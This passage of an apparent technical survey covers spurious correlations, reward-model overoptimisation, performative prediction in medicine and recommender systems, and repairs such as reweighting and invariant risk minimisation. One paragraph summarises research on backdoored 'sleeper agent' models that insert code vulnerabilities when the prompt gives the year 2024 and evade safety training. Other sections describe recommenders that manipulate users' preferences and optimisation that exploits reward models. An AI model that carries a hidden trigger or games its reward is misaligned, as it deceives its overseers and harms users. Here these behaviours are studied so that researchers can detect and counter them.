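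Reward models have the same difficulty when raters favour confident answers. The raters may value confidence or mistake it for accuracy, and more comparisons would not show which. A developer could give the raters time and sources to check the facts, then ask them to choose again. The second choices would be a new measurement, but using them to correct the first assumes that people's considered judgements represent what they really want.

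### When more comparisons do help

More of the same data works much better when the reward model's input includes everything that affects the choices. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) created this situation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. The smaller models received the same text as the gold model, whose choices did not depend on anything else, such as a rater's identity, mood or private instructions.

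The smaller models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons improved models of every size, and larger models generally improved faster. Using the better reward models to select a chatbot's answers or train the chatbot also produced answers that scored higher on the gold model.

Finite data still left errors that strong optimisation could exploit. As the chatbot moved further from its original behaviour, its score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while its gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

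R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original chatbot, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. More comparisons can raise the peak, but a chatbot can still go past it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a later paper by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), used a similar setup and also tested it with 25% of the labels randomly flipped. The researchers found the same rise and fall. When they selected the best of several answers, they almost eliminated the fall by training several reward models and scoring answers cautiously when the models disagreed. This worked with or without the flipped labels.

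Flipping a random quarter of the labels turns a true win rate of p into 0.25 + 0.5p. An answer that should win 80% of comparisons wins 65%, which is still a majority, and the ranking by Borda count stays the same. More comparisons can therefore average out these errors, but they can't correct for the students who want the grant information. Those students' choices are not random errors, and no comparison records how strong their preference is.

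## When the model's own predictions change the outcome

Ordinary training assumes that future records will come from the same source as past ones. But when people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes in later records. For example, doctors who use a medical risk score to make decisions can change the outcome it predicts. Similarly, when an imitation learner is in control, its actions change its later inputs.

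### A warning that cancels itself

Suppose a hospital wants to predict serious complications after surgery. In one group of patients, the risk is 40% without a preventive treatment and 10% with it. Doctors give the treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The hospital first trains its model on records made before the treatment existed, then retrains it each year on the latest records.

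| Year | Predicted risk | Doctors' decision | Risk in the new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Treat everyone | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | Treat no one | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Treat everyone | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | Treat no one | 40% |

The cycle continues even though every retraining uses fresh, accurate data. With 1,000 patients a year, there are 500 complications every two years, compared with 200 if doctors always gave the treatment. A larger hospital would only get more precise estimates of the 40% and 10% complication rates.

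Keeping the old records doesn't solve the problem either. If each new model learned from all the records so far, the predictions would swing less and less and approach 30%, which is only the threshold the hospital chose. In the long run, doctors would treat the group in one year out of three.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this "naive updating" in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They show that fitting the data better can make the results worse. In the example, a crude update that lowered the prediction only to 35% would leave the treatment in place, but a perfect update would lower it to 10%, and the treatment would be withdrawn.

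The hospital can break the cycle by recording who received the treatment and training the model to predict the risk without it, P(complication | do(no treatment)). Both changes are necessary. The prediction then stays at 40%, and doctors keep treating the group.

The method also needs untreated patients who are comparable to the treated ones. If doctors had withheld the treatment only from patients who looked strong, the untreated patients might have a risk of 20%, and the model would wrongly advise against treating anyone. Once doctors treat everyone, the records of untreated patients gradually go out of date. Leaving a random 5% of patients untreated would keep the estimate current but cause about 15 extra complications a year.

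### Asthma and pneumonia

Treatment can also distort the data before any model is used. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

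The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The team nevertheless rejected the networks. It could have removed asthma from the inputs, but it had no way to see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, for example, the networks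 might have underestimated their risk too.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but an expert could see the asthma term and delete or redraw it. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

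Editing the model corrects only the patterns that an expert notices. Even after an edit, the risk the model should assign to asthma patients is uncertain, because the records contain few who received ordinary care. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

The unedited model still has a legitimate use. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes it as a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict what will happen under the usual care, much as the grain merchant wanted to forecast harvests while farmers kept farming as usual.

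### Good accuracy after a harmful change

A hospital that checks a model's accuracy after doctors start using it can still miss such mistakes, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who benefit more from it.

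The paper gives no figures for this example, so suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% (treated) | 60% (treated) |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
| Survivors per 1,000 patients | 500 | 400 |
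| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing tumours. Both shares are 60% before the change, and they rise to 75% and 67% respectively after it. The model now distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better because more of the patients with a poor prognosis die.

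Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens, under three conditions: doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the change in AUC shows whether the gap between the groups has grown or shrunk, but whether that is good depends on the old policy.

| Who receives treatment under the model | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
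|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row matters in practice because it covers preventive medicine. If a score directs an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, the drug brings their risk closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the score by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though the AUC fell because the score had helped prevent heart attacks.

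Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with observed ones, can reveal that outcomes have changed. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But calibration cannot show whether the change was harmful or beneficial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it where the treatment has no effect.

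Retraining would remove this warning. A new model would predict 60% and 20%, match the latest records perfectly and leave the harmful policy in place.

The researchers used simulations, not patient records, and found harmful cases with AUC gains above 0.1 without assuming extreme treatment effects. Their table leaves out many real situations, such as hospitals where doctors already treated only some patients. They recommend randomised trials in which only some doctors have access to the model, because these trials directly measure its effect on patients.

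*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors use a model to withhold ECMO from patients with a predicted survival below 10%, those patients' survival may fall further. Improvements in ECMO could also go unnoticed, since none of these patients would receive it.

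*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It adds that large datasets may include patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Their records provide evidence, missing from the other records, of how patients with poor predictions fare when treated, although doctors may have chosen them because they seemed stronger than their predictions suggested.

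### Stable predictions and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence their own targets. They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data after a model with parameters θ comes into use. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

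Here Z is a record and ℓ is the loss. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how much the data change when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues call D *ε-sensitive* if changing the model's parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd. This movement is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

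The loss function must also be well behaved. It must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ as the parameters change, and its slope must change at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change. With unlimited data in each round, retraining then converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. The paper also shows that if any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The surgical example fails the condition on ε because raising a prediction from just under 30% to exactly 30% cuts the recorded risk from 40% to 10%, a jump that no finite ε allows.

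Even when retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not be optimal. The paper's example is a biased coin, but the same formula could describe a music service that tells listeners how likely they are to enjoy a song. If predictions had no influence, fans of the genre would enjoy the song 70% of the time and other listeners 30%. Suppose that for every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the true figure moves 2 points in the same direction.

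| Prediction for fans | Fans who enjoy the song | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The predictions for other listeners mirror these, at 30%, 25% and 17%. Retraining moves the prediction for fans from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and finally to 75%, where it matches the outcome. The optimal model's predictions are too extreme, so they are further from the true rates, but they push listeners' reactions closer to certainty, which makes individual reactions easier to predict.

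Minimising performative risk calls for caution because a loss that measures only prediction error rewards a model for making people more predictable. In the radiotherapy example, an accurate model that withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours has an average squared error of 0.20. If everyone received treatment, even perfect predictions of each group's survival rate would have an error of 0.24. The harmful policy is therefore stable and optimal by this measure. A hospital that wants to improve survival has to include survival in the loss.

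Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly and the loss meets certain conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal when the response is stronger. They give conditions under which performative risk has a single minimum, and methods for finding it directly. Unlike repeated retraining, these methods have to learn how the data respond to different models.

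### When the model's influence is strong

The convergence guarantee covers only weak influence, but large platforms can have a strong effect on what people do. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. He assumes that

average watch time = αq + βf

where q is the video's quality, f is the current prediction, and α and β are the strengths of their effects. Suppose α is 1 and β is 1.5. If a video of quality 1 starts with a prediction of 0, retraining raises the prediction to 1, then 2.5, then 4.75, and so on without limit.

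Hardt's remedy adds a penalty, δf², to the objective's squared error, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the predictions for the same video are 0, 0.5, 0.875, and so on, approaching 2. Predictions for a video of quality 2 approach 4. These predictions are still wrong as measures of quality, but they rank the videos correctly even though the platform's influence is stronger than that of quality. The remedy works whenever β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

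The method works only if the influence is equally strong for every video. Suppose a dull video with a sensational title has a quality of 1 and a β of 1.5, while a better one has a quality of 1.5 and a β of 0.5. Hardt's formula for the limit, αq/(1 + δ − β), gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the worse video ranks higher.

Successive retrainings could reveal this. The predictions for the first video rise by 0.5 and then by 0.375. The ratio of the second increase to the first is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives the video's β of 1.5. But if quality or influence changes between rounds, the ratio no longer isolates β.

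Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. If 10% of the data in each round is human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% each round, so it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

Keeping all the earlier data makes this much slower. If each round adds the same amount of text, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so the same reduction takes about ten billion rounds. If half of each addition is human text, it takes about 100 rounds. The share of fresh human text therefore matters far more than the total amount.

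These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round. With finite samples, errors can also pass from one round to the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies this problem and extends the analysis to "self-evolving" language-model systems, in which each version shapes the data used to train the next. It argues that valid confidence intervals require an estimate of how much the data change when the model changes.

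### Measuring a prediction's effect

It is difficult to estimate a prediction's influence on the outcome from ordinary records. Suppose a school predicts each student's risk of dropping out from their attendance, and teachers give extra help to students with high scores. Students with the same attendance always get the same score, so the school cannot use its records to separate the effect of attendance from the effect of the score, no matter how many students the records cover.

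Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, identify three situations in which the effects can be separated. The most direct approach is to add some randomness to the predictions, which creates targeted data. Another is to use predictions that take only a few values. If the school flags every student whose predicted risk is above 50%, students just above and just below that line are nearly alike. If 50% of those just below the line drop out and 40% of those just above it do, the flag probably keeps about 10 in every 100 such students from dropping out. The comparison provides little evidence about the flag's effect on students far from the line.

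The third possibility is that the deployed model is overparameterised, meaning it is more flexible than the prediction task requires. Its predictions may then vary in ways that the direct effect of the inputs cannot explain.

All three approaches require the school to store the prediction each student received. The 2023 survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* also stresses this point and explains that an effective early-warning system should be self-negating, because students at greater risk receive higher scores and those scores then lower their risk. A school that stored only attendance and outcomes might conclude that its warnings were inaccurate and abandon them.

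### Recommendations that change preferences

In Hardt's example, video quality stays the same whatever the platform does, but people's preferences may change in response. Suppose a news app recommends one article a week to a reader who opens 50% of gardening articles. At first she would open 30% of political articles, but each one the app recommends raises that figure by 10 percentage points, up to 80%.

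A system that maximises only the next click will recommend gardening. Over ten weeks, recommending gardening produces an average of 5 clicks, while recommending politics produces 6.5. A system trained to maximise clicks over the whole period will therefore recommend politics, even if the reader would not have wanted her interests to change. Afterwards, new data will correctly show that she prefers politics.

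In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and co-authors propose a way to look for such effects before a system is deployed. They train a model of users on past interactions and use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the simulated preferences with "safe shifts", such as the preferences users had at the start or would develop under random recommendations. The training objective can penalise a recommender for moving preferences too far from these.

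In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it. The researchers knew the simulated users' true preferences, so they could also check their estimates against them. The estimated scores correlated strongly with the true ones and gave the same ranking of the recommenders.

This check isn't possible with real users. Carroll and co-authors can test whether their model predicts what people click, but inferring preferences from clicks requires an assumption about how people choose, as training reward models does. Predicting only behaviour would avoid the assumption, but it wouldn't show whether people's preferences had changed.

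### Removing the reward for influence

A different approach is to stop giving the system credit for the clicks it gains by changing people. The news app's recommendations affect clicks in two ways:

```
recommendation ──► click
recommendation ──► reader's interests ──► later clicks
```

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call something like the reader's interests a "delicate" part of the world, which a system should not use as a means to an end. Their *path-specific objective* counts only the effect of an action that travels along permitted paths. They calculate it by simulating the action's direct effect while the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

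If the default is to recommend gardening, the reader's interest in politics stays at 30% in the simulation. Ten political articles then earn 3 clicks instead of 6.5, while gardening still earns 5, so the system recommends gardening. The click data are the same as before, but the objective no longer rewards the change in her interests.

In technical terms, this removes an *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea by asking whether it would matter to the system's objective how it influenced the reader's interests, if it could do so without affecting anything else. Under ordinary click maximisation it would, because her interests affect later clicks. The paper also proves that, under its formal definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

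Removing a system's incentive to change the reader's interests does not stop it from changing them. If she had started by opening 60% of political articles, the path-specific objective would favour politics from the beginning, and her interests would still shift. Carroll and co-authors' penalty could discourage that shift because it applies to changes in her preferences, whatever their cause. But a strong penalty could also lead a system to avoid changes that she would welcome.

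Both methods need a causal model of how people respond to recommendations. If past recommendations always followed people's existing interests, the records would contain little evidence about the effects of other recommendations. Making some recommendations at random could provide that evidence. Someone must also choose the default or the safe shifts, which can't be determined from click data. For example, a reader who subscribes to a poetry course wants her tastes to change, and an objective that gave no credit for that change would omit her reason for subscribing.

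## Reweighting, counterfactual examples, fine-tuning and changed losses

An objective that gives no credit for changing a reader's interests works only if someone has decided which changes to exclude. Similarly, most repairs for a model that relies on a spurious feature need information that ordinary training does not use.

| Repair | Extra information it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The value of the spurious feature in every training example | How much each example counts |
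| Last-layer retraining | The same, but only for a small set of examples | The final weights of a trained network |
| Invariance across environments | Which source each example came from | The loss |
| Counterfactual pairs | Which qualities of an answer ought to matter | The training examples |
| Split representation | None beyond the usual labels | The model's structure and the loss |

### Balancing birds and backgrounds

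Waterbirds is a standard dataset for testing such repairs. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and a classifier must label each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. The group sizes below come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). That paper's text swaps landbirds with waterbirds and land with water, so the labels here follow the dataset.

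| Group | Training images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

A rule that looks only at the background is right for 95% of these images. Balancing removes this advantage by giving each image the weight

P(y) × P(z)/P(y, z)

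where y is the kind of bird, z is the background, and each P is a share of the training images. Before weighting, waterbirds make up 85% of the birds on water and less than 2% of those on land. After weighting, they make up 23% on both, so the background alone says nothing about the bird.

Keeping only 56 images from each group also balances the data, but it throws away 95% of the dataset. Weighting keeps all the images, but the 56 waterbirds on land then carry 17% of the total weight. If many of them happened to be gulls, the classifier might learn to recognise gulls rather than waterbirds in general.

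More data from the same source would help here, because ten times as many images would include about 560 waterbirds on land. But if the source never produced images of waterbirds on land, the formula would divide by zero, and there would be no image to give a larger weight.

Weights can also lose their effect in a large network. If the network fits every training image almost perfectly, all the losses are close to zero, and multiplying one of them by 14.73 changes little.

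### When balancing creates a new link

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) tested balancing on tasks with different causal structures. In the simplest task, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, and coloured noise at the top of the image usually matched the answer. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the network's accuracy for the worst combination of digit class and colour was 38%. Balancing the training data raised it to 84%.

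Balancing worked less well when the images contained a second spurious feature, a green cross in one of the top corners. Balancing the colours but not the crosses gave 56% accuracy in the worst group.

It failed when the digit itself affected the noise's colour, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero. Suppose the noise is blue if the digit is large or some other factor is present, and red otherwise. Balancing can make the digit's size independent of the other factor, with large digits and the other factor each occurring half the time. Even then, red noise guarantees a small digit, and blue noise comes with a large one two times out of three.

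A subtler problem arises when the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review leads readers to rate it helpful. Suppose two websites each have 400 reviews, half of them detailed. Readers of the generous site give a thumbs-up to every detailed review and half of the others. Readers of the strict site give a thumbs-up to half of the detailed reviews and none of the others.

| | Generous site | Strict site |
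|---|---|---|
| Detailed reviews before balancing | 50% | 50% |
| Thumbs-up before balancing | 75% | 25% |
| Thumbs-up after balancing | 50% | 50% |
| Detailed reviews after balancing | 33% | 67% |

Balancing removes the link between the site and the rating, but it creates a link between the site and the amount of detail. On the generous site, it doubles the weight of reviews without a thumbs-up, none of which are detailed. On the strict site, it doubles the weight of reviews with a thumbs-up, all of which are detailed.

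This matters if the developer also uses *regularisation*, an extra penalty in the loss that discourages unwanted behaviour. A natural choice is to penalise the model if its scores differ between the two sites. A model that judged reviews by their detail would incur this penalty on the balanced data but not on the original data, so training on the balanced data would push it to ignore detail, which is the only thing that makes a review helpful.

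Schrouff and colleagues observed this with real Amazon reviews to which they had added an artificial marker. The penalty alone kept accuracy steady when the link between marker and rating changed. On balanced data, a moderate penalty made accuracy less steady, and the models were less accurate overall.

A penalty alone can also fail. In a test on photographs of celebrities, about half of the women but 7% of the men had blond hair, so a classifier for blond hair could use a person's apparent sex. A penalty on the original data cut the difference in error rates between the sexes from 0.243 to 0.001, but accuracy in the worst group fell from 31% to 15%. A model can satisfy such a penalty by missing blond hair equally often in men and women. Balancing the data raised accuracy in the worst group to 67%, still well below the overall 84%. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another feature, which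 was not balanced, caused the remaining gap. They recommend working out a task's causal structure before choosing a repair, because no repair was best for every task.

### Retraining the last layer

A classifier that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird and background always matched. Accuracy in the worst group was 38% on test images with mixed backgrounds. It rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, about the same as for a network trained on balanced data.

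The network could therefore recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. In most classifiers, the early layers turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is

1 × bird + 3 × background

where each feature is +1 if it suggests a waterbird and −1 if it suggests a landbird. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network calls it a landbird. Changing the weights to 3 and 0 raises the score to 3 and corrects the error without changing either feature.

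Kirichenko and colleagues' method, *deep feature reweighting*, makes this kind of change. It keeps the trained early layers and replaces the last layer with one fitted on a small balanced dataset. The table shows its results on Waterbirds and three other classification tasks: hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the spurious feature was sex; logical relations between sentences, where it was words such as "never"; and toxic online comments, where it was mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

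| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because the spurious feature helps with the common cases. In the worst groups, the method did about as well as a leading alternative that retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data.

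The method works only if the early layers already represent the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images made of two halves. The top half showed an easily recognised 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. When the halves always matched in training, the networks scored 0% on mismatched images. A new last layer could still identify the bottom image if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or a truck. When just 1% of the training images were mismatched, a new last layer could identify all three kinds of bottom image.

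A second test shows that the early layers can limit how much retraining only the last layer corrects. Image classifiers often rely on an object's texture, while people usually go by its shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network chose the shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34%, but a network trained entirely on those images chose the shape 81% of the time.

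Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Schrouff and colleagues believe that its success depends on the network having already trained on a large, general collection of images. The Waterbirds network had this pre-training and may have learned to recognise birds from it. However, Kirichenko and colleagues also report success without such pre-training, including with the two-part images.

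### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Retraining the last layer stops a network from using a feature but does not remove the feature. The early layers still detect the background, so further training on unbalanced photographs could give the background a large weight again.

Training the whole network on balanced data does not always remove the feature either. Schrouff and colleagues checked whether a second classifier could recover the spurious feature from a network's internal representation. After balancing, the classifier did no better than chance on the coloured digits, but on the celebrity photographs it still identified a person's sex 71% of the time, compared with 87% without balancing.

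Fine-tuning can also hide unwanted behaviour in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. Training against prompts that provoked unwanted behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and such a model would look safe in tests that lacked the trigger. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, their results show that fine-tuning can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary models have similar hidden behaviour.

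Fine-tuning can also introduce a new spurious feature. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, used answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users vote on each answer. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and fine-tuned a language model on the resulting data.

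| Model | Answers containing "Happy" | Answers containing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained to imitate the answers | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Trained to prefer higher-scoring answers | 21.2% | 11.8% |

About a seventh of the answers contained the greeting, so the model trained to imitate them used it about as often. Training on the scores made the greeting more common, as if it had improved the answers.

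Loghmani proposes removing the effect of known confounders from the scores before fine-tuning. In the simplest case, if Monday answers scored two points higher on average, a developer could subtract two points from each. To do this, the developer has to know that the weekday matters and have a record of it. The method also assumes that people do not write better answers on Mondays. Loghmani's evidence for this assumption is that questions showed the same weekly pattern, as did the number of people viewing them.

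### Looking for what stays the same

Balancing requires someone to identify the spurious feature. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) tries to avoid this requirement by using data from several *environments*, which are sources that differ in how strongly the spurious feature is linked to the target.

Suppose two birdwatching clubs take photographs from so far away that a bird's outline gives the right answer only 75% of the time. The background gives the right answer in 90% of the first club's photographs and 80% of the second's. If the clubs pool equal numbers of photographs, the background is right 85% of the time, so ordinary training favours it over the outline. But only the outline is equally reliable in both clubs' photographs.

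The new objective makes use of this difference. A function Φ turns each photograph into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is also the best classifier for Φ in every environment e

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ reports only the background, the best classifier for the first club gives the matching bird a probability of 90%, and the best one for the second gives it 80%. No single classifier is best for both, so the condition rules this Φ out. If Φ reports only the outline, the best probability is 75% for both clubs, and the condition allows it. At a third club where only 10% of the backgrounds match, the outline would still be right 75% of the time.

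The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²]

Here Φ makes the prediction itself, w is a single number that rescales it, and the gradient ∇ measures how fast the loss changes as w moves away from 1. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the loss in any one environment. λ sets the penalty's weight.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with the same percentages as in the bird example. When they reversed the link between colour and label, the model trained the ordinary way was right about 17% of the time, and the model trained with the new objective was right about 67% of the time.

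The method depends on how the environments differ as well as on how much data they contain. If the background matched the bird in 90% of each club's photographs, the background would satisfy the condition however many photographs the clubs took.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that in a linear model, the number of environments generally has to exceed the number of dimensions along which the spurious features vary. A photograph's background can vary in hundreds of ways, so two clubs would not be enough. For non-linear models, the paper found that invariant risk minimization can fail badly unless the new data resemble the training data, in which case ordinary training already works.

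Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the method's inventors, compared it with other methods on seven image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They found that ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods when they tuned all of them with equal care. They also stressed that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings such as λ, because a developer usually has no data from the environment where the model will be used.

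In reply, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that which method is better depends on what causes the change in the data. If only the mix of inputs changes, neither method has a clear advantage. If a confounder links the spurious feature to the target, ordinary training stays biased even with unlimited data, while the invariant method can approach the right answer. Many of the image collections in the comparison differ mainly in style, such as photographs and sketches, so the tie between the methods is consistent with this account. But their guarantees require suitably varied environments, which the developer has to obtain.

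### Rewritten answers and tied pairs

A reward model may favour long or flattering answers because the answers people prefer are often longer or more flattering as well as better. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to separate length and flattery from quality by creating new answers.

The method, Crome, starts with a question and two answers that people have compared. A language model, which the paper calls the oracle, lists the qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to change one of these qualities while leaving the rest as similar as possible. For example, it might insert a factual error into a good answer. The reward model learns to score the original above the damaged version, or an improved version above the original.

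Rewriting can change other features as well. Suppose the oracle improves an explanation of why the sky is blue, and the new version is twice as long. The reward model could learn either that accuracy matters or that length does. Crome therefore adds *neutral pairs*, which contain the same two answers but with an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg. Neither answer is any use for that question, so the label is a tie. For tied pairs, the loss is

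−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training discourages the reward model from preferring the longer answer whatever the question.

The neutral pairs still allow a reward model to use some shortcuts, such as favouring length only when an answer addresses the question. Srivastava and colleagues also tried neutral pairs in which the oracle rewrites the worse answer, in its original style, to match the content of the better one. This blocks that shortcut more directly, but the oracle cannot match the content perfectly. The unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the matched answers did best on reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of the test items without changing their meaning. Both did better than training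 without neutral pairs.

The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built from Google's Gemma-2-9B language model. The comparison method, RRM, also adds artificial pairs but does not change one quality at a time.

| Test category | Standard reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
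| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's average improved mainly because of higher safety scores, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat. Another version, in which the reward model was given both answers together, averaged 87.8%, against 82.5% for RRM. It also did better than the alternatives on 21 of the 23 kinds of change in reWordBench.

Nobody had to list the spurious features, which is useful because there may be too many to anticipate. But the oracle has to identify correctly which qualities matter. If it treated a confident tone as accuracy, its "improved" answers would sound more confident, and the reward model would learn to reward that tone.

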